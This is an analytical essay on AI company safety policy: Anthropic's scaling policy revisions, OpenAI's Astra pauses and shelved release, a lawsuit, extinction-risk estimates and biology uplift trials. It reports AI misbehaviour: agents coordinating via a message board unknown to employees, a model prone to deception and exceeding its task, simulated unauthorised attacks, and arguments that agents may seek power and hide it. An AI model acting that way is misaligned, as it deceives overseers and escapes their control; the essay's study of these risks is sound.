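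Khlaaf could fairly cite these numbers, but they don't show that catastrophe research caused the gap. Strauss and colleagues compared research on models before release with research on how people use them afterwards, which isn't the same as comparing catastrophe research with research on present harms. Anthropic's weapons classifiers aim to prevent catastrophes but run on live traffic, and a developer can make a model less biased before releasing it. Universities did only slightly better, with 6 percent of their papers matching. Strauss and colleagues think concern about existential risk spread to universities too, through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. But companies also keep the records of how people use chatbots, and outside researchers rarely see them, which could explain part of the academic shortfall. Publications are also an imperfect guide to effort, because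 a company can improve its fraud filters without writing a paper about it.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and ideas about existential risk, but their counts don't show how much each contributes. Commercial pressure seems to explain more of the details. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that companies worry about immediate harms that hurt their brand. An offensive answer that spreads on social media will therefore probably get quick attention. A chatbot that keeps lonely users talking for hours may be good for business, at least until the company is sued. Closing a catastrophe team wouldn't give the company any more reason to study the harm to those users.

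Staff numbers and budgets would be much better evidence, but no major AI company appears to publish figures that separate catastrophe prevention from work on everyday harms. The closest figure is Constantin's report that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in overhead, and there is no matching figure for fraud or crisis conversations. Even a full breakdown for one year wouldn't prove that work on catastrophes crowds out work on everyday harms, because both budgets could be growing, and some tools, such as classifiers, serve both purposes. A better test would follow one company over several years to see whether its everyday safety teams shrank, or grew more slowly, as it hired people to work on catastrophes.

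## The objection that companies cannot restrain themselves

Some critics accept that the risks are real and the research is competent, but doubt that a company will act on the results when doing so is expensive. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release, but the company's leaders make the decision.

OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *Slamming on the Brakes* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. That is about $1 billion every two weeks. If delaying a new model by two weeks cost OpenAI 5 percent of that, it would lose about $50 million. The selfish company in the earlier example had an expected loss of the same amount each year from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so it would gain from the delay only if the two weeks of work removed more than a year's risk. Society's expected loss was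 $1 billion a year, so everyone else would want the delay even if it removed only a tenth of a year's risk.

The 5 percent is a guess, and the cost could be much higher if customers left for good. According to Liu, some OpenAI investors were already disappointed that its revenue had grown only 18 percent over the previous quarter, while Anthropic had disclosed more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the same three months. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that when OpenAI shelved a model in September, users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, which are further behind, have huge incentives to release their latest models despite safety concerns.

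A catastrophe team can also benefit a company that never follows its advice. It reassures regulators and customers, helps with recruitment, and makes the product sound powerful. The company gets most of these benefits from employing the team and publishing its work, so the team's existence is weak evidence that the company restrains itself.

### Executives' warnings in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to impose the restraint they think AI companies lack. The groups are the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new advanced models. President Trump had so far encouraged the companies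 to police themselves, and Congress had stopped short of regulating them (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges five such practices, including the development of superintelligence and of AI systems that improve themselves. The plaintiffs cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the executives' own warnings that the technology could do catastrophic harm. They object that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

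The warnings make it hard for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but they don't prove that building a particular model breaks the law. The day after the groups sued, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

An order against all five companies would mean that none of them had to pause alone, though developers in other countries could carry on. The suit might also make companies less candid, because if plaintiffs can quote executives' warnings and frank risk reports in court, company lawyers will want fewer of them.

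### Research that companies have reason to do

Incentives also affect what safety researchers study. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams examined this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They sorted 80 papers on safe AI development, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, into nine approaches. Companies have good reasons to keep some safety work secret, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from each approach, regardless of how much it had published.

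They found three areas with few or no papers where they didn't expect companies' incentives to improve much. The first was "model organisms", which means deliberately building a model with a dangerous trait in order to study it. The others were multi-agent safety, which deals with problems when several AI systems interact, and safety by design, the attempt to build new kinds of AI that are safe from the start. By contrast, companies have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions, because customers want that.

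The forecast has held up only partly. Anthropic has since done substantial work on model organisms. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model to conceal an objective and had teams try to discover it. Companies that sell teams of agents now also have a business reason to work on multi-agent safety. For months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents cooperated by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Safety by design probably still has the weakest incentive, since it could mean replacing the kind of model the companies already sell.

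A company's incentives can change, but OpenAI's changed only after a public failure. That would be too late to prevent a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

With its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tried to compensate for weak incentives by making promises in advance. In the versions from 2023 to 2025, it matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. It called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

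However, the policy always had an exception. Williams and Freund describe how it grew in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

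Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. It also separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from the steps it thought the whole industry should take.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless the exception applies | No commitment to pause |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections, with stricter levels to follow | Anthropic keeps at least ASL-3, whatever others do |
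| Theft of a model by a state | Anthropic's own future security standard | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic makes an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Anthropic pursues the goals in its safety roadmap and recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" |

Anthropic gave up commitments about future safeguards, though it didn't weaken any already in place. Those commitments matter most to people who worry about how a company will behave when the stakes are higher.

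Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. US policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest protections also seemed impossible for a single company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

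Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It said doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

### Whether a lone pause would help

The main argument for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic stopped while the others continued, less careful companies could take the lead. Anthropic would also lose much of its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence other developers.

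The argument depends on how much more dangerous other companies become when a careful one pauses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies build frontier models. The careful one adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and the other four add 1 point each, for a total of 4.5. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4. But the others might gain its customers and staff, feel less pressure to match its safeguards, and become more dangerous as a result. The pause makes the world safer only if their combined risk rises by less than an eighth.

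Nobody seems to know whether the real figure is above or below that line. Williams and Freund also raise the opposing possibility that a company that gave up revenue to pause would send a credible signal that it took the danger seriously. This could move governments or rivals to act, which would lower the other companies' risk. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company keeps selling the model won't have the same effect.

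Any company can also make this argument. If all five companies consider themselves the careful one, each can conclude that its own pause would do harm, and none of them will pause. Anthropic may still be right that it is the careful one, but outsiders need some reason besides its own opinion to believe that.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a commitment in place that it won't follow. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on its exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each new model added little danger, even when that wasn't true.

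They are relaxed partly because they already thought an actual pause was unlikely, which concedes a lot to the critics. The more one doubts that Anthropic would have kept its promise under pressure, the less it lost by dropping it, and the less reason there is to rely on similar promises from other companies.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. The reports cover publicly released models, as well as models used only internally if Anthropic thinks they add significant risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because a model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Version 3.0 requires outside review only for models above a very high level of capability,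 and only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework". They would have liked it to promise a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum budget, or to require board approval before releasing especially capable models.

Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic is right that collective action is the problem and only strong regulation can solve it, then Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. Some people who had understood the pause commitment as binding lost trust in the company, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

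### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception, described earlier, that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without that clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. A safeguard that looked necessary when no similar model was available may therefore seem less useful once a rival has released one. The clause requires OpenAI to announce when it deliberately lowers its requirements, but OpenAI may not have to announce that it judged a safeguard less useful for this reason.

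The idea behind both provisions is sensible, because a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But small increases in risk add up. If five companies each raise the total risk by 2 percent, and each reasonably considers that increase too small to matter, the total rises by about 10 percent without any company breaking its own rules.

OpenAI starts with a high standard and may lower it in response to a less careful rival. Anthropic's earlier policy worked the same way. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with a lower standard and adopts stronger protections if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. If no company moves first, though, Anthropic's rule leaves everyone's protections as they are.

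### Two kinds of race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and other commentaries compare the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In this made-up version, each number is how much an outcome is worth to one company.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The company continues | 4 | 1 |

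The company gets one more point by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

Now suppose the company's leaders fear a catastrophe enough that racing ahead alone is worth only 2 to them. Continuing is still better if the rival continues, but pausing is better if the rival pauses. The companies then need a way to be sure that the other will pause, such as inspections of large training runs, rather than someone to punish them for continuing.

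Company leaders often talk as if they are in the second situation. In June 2026, Anthropic said that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, and OpenAI's leaders soon said something similar, according to Gizmodo. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown. After OpenAI paused some of its training, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was time to build tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries", as Forlini reports. In September, OpenAI promised to advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

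But a company in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, because it would benefit if its rivals listened. Such calls are weaker evidence than how companies act when slowing down would hurt them.

### The record so far

Three decisions between May 2025 and September 2026 give some idea of how companies act on worrying findings.

| Decision | What the policy required | What the company did | Cost | Who could check |
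|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 protections unless Anthropic could show that the model was below the weapons threshold | Added the protections and released the model | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | Outsiders could attack the filters, but couldn't inspect most of the security |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard | Paused some training and continued the rest under stricter controls | Delays, and monitoring that took about 20% extra computing power | OpenAI promised outside tests of the model, but outsiders couldn't verify the pause |
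| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No published pass mark for alignment tests | Cancelled the October release | A lost launch, though OpenAI kept the underlying model | Apparently only OpenAI |

#### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this. Its policy required it to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections, which included the classifiers described earlier and stronger security against theft.

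The case supports Anthropic fairly well. It adopted protections while unsure whether they were needed, and it says the policy led it to develop better classifiers than it would otherwise have had. It later judged the costs to the company reasonable, although Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has stressed how much effort the protections took.

But Anthropic didn't have to choose between safety and a launch, because the protections were ready when the model went on sale. It had also made the standard easier to meet just over a week before the release, by changing its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, but this is what critics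 mean when they say a company can adjust its own rules as a deadline approaches.

#### Astra

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 was a harder test, because the company stopped work it wanted to do. Forlini describes it as the first time OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet new security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI reported that its largest planned run was still on hold, along with a significant number of other workloads, while some Astra training and evaluation continued. It restarted that run on August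 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

Read plainly, the framework's instruction to "halt further development" required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI instead continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

OpenAI could defend itself in two ways. It could say that the instruction applied only once it had formally decided that Astra was Critical, by which time it had strengthened its protections and restarted the large run. The instruction would then be a weak constraint, because it never forced OpenAI to stop anything and OpenAI also decides when to make the formal finding. The better defence is that the framework requires OpenAI to *specify* adequate safeguards, and that it did so in August when it set new rules for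 isolation, network access and monitoring. If those rules amounted to a Critical standard, any work that met them could go ahead.

Outsiders can't tell whether they did. The planned update to the framework apparently hadn't appeared, so there was no published Critical standard to compare the new rules with. OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its policy reasonably well but done less than its wording required.

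By July 30, more than a week before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Axios was reporting that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The clearest stoppage, the two-week pause, therefore followed an embarrassing public incident. The threshold finding led to narrower pauses and probably helped keep the large run on hold.

OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it hasn't given a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, though it doesn't include the cost of the delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the pause to affect later releases more than the next one.

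Four days before OpenAI described its slowdown, Anthropic said that no pause was necessary on its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been correct, since the two companies' models and safeguards differ. Still, the episode shows that a company that slows down can't count on its main rival to do the same.

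#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its title. Saachi Jain, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

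This is the best example of restraint among the three, because OpenAI gave up a planned release one day before DevDay, its conference for software developers. Jackson credits the company for this. But OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions, so it lost a launch and some time, but not most of what it had spent on the model.

After the August pause, Liu reported online speculation that AI companies might start blaming safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. Others assumed the warnings were marketing. Jackson finds this unconvincing for September, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and OpenAI must have noticed.

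Businesses don't want an agent that lies about its work or uses systems without permission, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly matched its safety concerns. A harder test of restraint would be a model that works perfectly for paying customers but gives unusual help to someone making a weapon. The decision to limit Astra's advanced cyber functions to chosen testers was closer to that test, because many honest customers would have paid for those functions.

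Outsiders had more evidence about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had released it. On the day OpenAI shelved its successor, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Before release, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both findings could be accurate, because the tests covered different situations. But they show how much a judgement that a model is safe enough can depend on who chooses the tests.

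### Decisions that nobody publishes

All three cases became public because the company announced them. A company has little reason to announce that its safety staff raised an alarm and the executives went ahead anyway.

Suppose one company gets 20 worrying results in a year, delays a model over two of them and ignores the rest. A second company gets only two worrying results and delays a model over each. If both announce only their delays, their public records are identical, even though the first company ignored most of its warnings. Announcements can also understate restraint, because a company might drop a dangerous project early and never mention it. Counting announced delays therefore cannot show whether companies more often ignore warnings or act on them without saying so.

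The cases also come from only two companies. Google, Meta and SpaceX may have had no comparable findings, or may have had them and continued. The delays were all short, so they don't show whether a company would wait a year for a safeguard while a rival took its customers.

Some published documents narrow the gap. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it decided to continue, and Williams and Freund said in early 2026 that no other frontier company did this in a structured way for both its public and its internal models. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish the reasoning behind major releases, but that doesn't cover a decision to keep training a model the public doesn't know about. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing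 any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for doing so.

Jackson concludes that OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether companies may release them. Governments wouldn't lose revenue by blocking a release, although officials have pressures of their own and would need staff who could understand the tests. California's current laws mostly require disclosure, so companies still decide whether to release their models.

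OpenAI now supports shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as set out in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on November 30, 2026. Developers would have to show at each agreed threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the plan, notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a company would need to pass it. An agreement would also have to settle who reviews that evidence and who can order a company to stop.

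## How likely are these catastrophes?

Earlier examples used an invented figure, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Nobody has measured the real chance, and supporters of catastrophe research disagree about whether it is small.

Some people think a catastrophe is unlikely but would be so bad that companies should prepare anyway. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls AI-assisted biological attacks "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios. It adds in a footnote that Anthropic's staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

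Others think the probability is high. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, then told the BBC that 10 percent was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

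The most detailed warning that week came from Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI and was now joining the board of its nonprofit. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) starts with the automation of AI research, which OpenAI has predicted could be possible within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve their own successors, and within six months AI methods might advance more than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented nearly a decade ago.

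Christiano's second point is that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for getting results, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing if that earns more reward. If a company builds superintelligence without better alignment methods, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently and says "most people could die". Christiano puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply that if the first year passes safely, the risk rises to about 6 percent in each of the following two years.

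In 2023, Christiano already estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die (Fortune, 2023). The newer statement differs mainly in how soon the danger might come. It depends heavily on how much AI would speed up AI research, and Christiano calls the evidence on that "very uncertain".

| Who | When | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
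| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover, with many or most people dead | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
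| Christiano | 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within three years | 15% |

The first two rows come from a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They and the AI experts tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Their estimates are four years old and predate almost everything that alarmed Christiano.

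The highest number in the table is about 65 times the lowest, but the rows describe different events. People could lose control of AI without dying out, and things could go "really, really badly" in many other ways. A biological attack that kills thousands would count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but none of the rows gives the chance of one, so a company can't use the table to decide how much to spend on a weapons filter.

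### Why these estimates are weak

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster could estimate the risk by counting past cases. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimates stay about the same whichever reasonable set of accidents they count. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. These provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

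Forecasters need fewer past cases when they have a good theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how impacts become rarer as size increases, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one would occur. Forecasters have no comparable theory linking an AI model's abilities to the collapse of civilisation.

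That leaves personal judgement, which people often trust when the forecaster has a good record. But Narayanan and Kapoor show why a record is little help with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except that they never give a figure below 1 percent. The second forecaster would overstate a 1 in a million risk ten thousandfold. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

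Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules can also push estimates up, because they set no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens.

Even a good estimate can mislead people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15 percent as techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Inside an AI company, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios. People outside the company may take the number literally, as they would if told that a plane had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

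These arguments weaken the case for government restrictions on AI when that case relies on a 10 percent chance of extinction. They are less of a problem for catastrophe research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their main concern is that a democratic government must justify limits on people's freedom, and a company doesn't need to meet that standard before it pays for its own filter.

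The same arguments count against confidently low estimates. Someone who says the risk is one in a million has no more past cases to count than someone who says 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants restrictions, so they set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. Placing the burden there is reasonable for lawmaking, but it doesn't affect the size of the risk.

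*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of a disaster without large statistical trials to support them. NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better. Hickman, who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this works for AI progress, where questions come up often and have clear answers. The dispute is mostly about whether skill at those questions carries over to predicting extinction.

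### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose a company produces a careful argument that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the possibility of a mistake:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

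Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't. In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it were:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

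The chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to estimate.

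Experts do make such mistakes when lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Two researchers also found a gap in the accelerator analysis, after the machine had been running for five years. When they corrected it, their estimate of the risk was even lower than the old limit, so the original conclusion held despite the gap.

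Applied to AI, the formula mostly weakens precise claims that the risk is low. Suppose a company estimates in its safety case that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. Outside reviewers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the case has a serious gap, and that such a gap would make the chance of a catastrophe 1 in 1,000. The total chance is then about 1 in 20,000, roughly 50 times the company's estimate. A 1 in 20 chance of a gap seems fair, given what outside reviewers found in Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

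But the formula doesn't support a 10 percent estimate either. Ord and colleagues say that the effect reverses for very high estimates, and it can lower moderate ones too. Suppose someone argues that the chance of extinction is 10 percent. If the argument is as likely to be wrong as right, and the chance would be 0.1 percent if it were wrong, the overall estimate falls to about 5 percent. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards whatever seemed plausible without it, and people disagree widely about what that is.

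That starting point is the formula's weakness because, as Ord and colleagues concede, people have very little idea what value to use for P(X|not A). Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the formula requires three made-up numbers instead of one.

It does give some practical advice that doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A second argument based on different assumptions can reveal errors in the first. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail only 1 time in 400. So a company might reduce its uncertainty more by paying for a different kind of test, or for a reviewer who starts from scratch, than by repeating the same test.

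Ord and colleagues also suggest checking an estimate of how likely a huge disaster is against smaller, more common disasters. For AI, there are some small cases to check against, and a few experiments on people.

### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

AI helps a great deal with writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. In trials that Anthropic described in 2025, people had up to two days to write one. Those who could use Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

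*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems that people solve at a computer (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

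The results in a real laboratory are very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. They received no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

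The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates for both groups, and a separate panel of biology experts and superforecasters made predictions.

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Panel's forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

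Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

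Less demanding measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

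The trial suggests why written tests can exaggerate the danger. Models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices were poorly placed to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

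This is the best direct evidence for the sceptics, and it also shows that forecasts can turn out to be wrong when someone checks them. The panel was predicting the result of an ordinary experiment a few months away, and still expected AI to more than double the success rate.

But the trial used models that are now old. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Anthropic had put its stricter weapons protections on Opus 4 that May, as a precaution. The trial suggests that models of that generation were less dangerous than Anthropic feared, though Anthropic had no such result when it had to decide. No laboratory trial of similar size with newer models seems to have appeared since.

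The trial also differed from a real attack. The work was easier because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project or do anything dangerous with the result. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask a friend for help. The trial is even weaker evidence about trained scientists, who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

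### Who has tried to use AI for dangerous biology?

Anthropic looked for biological misuse of its own models, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases from the previous eight months. All five involved working scientists, and the users got around Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries.

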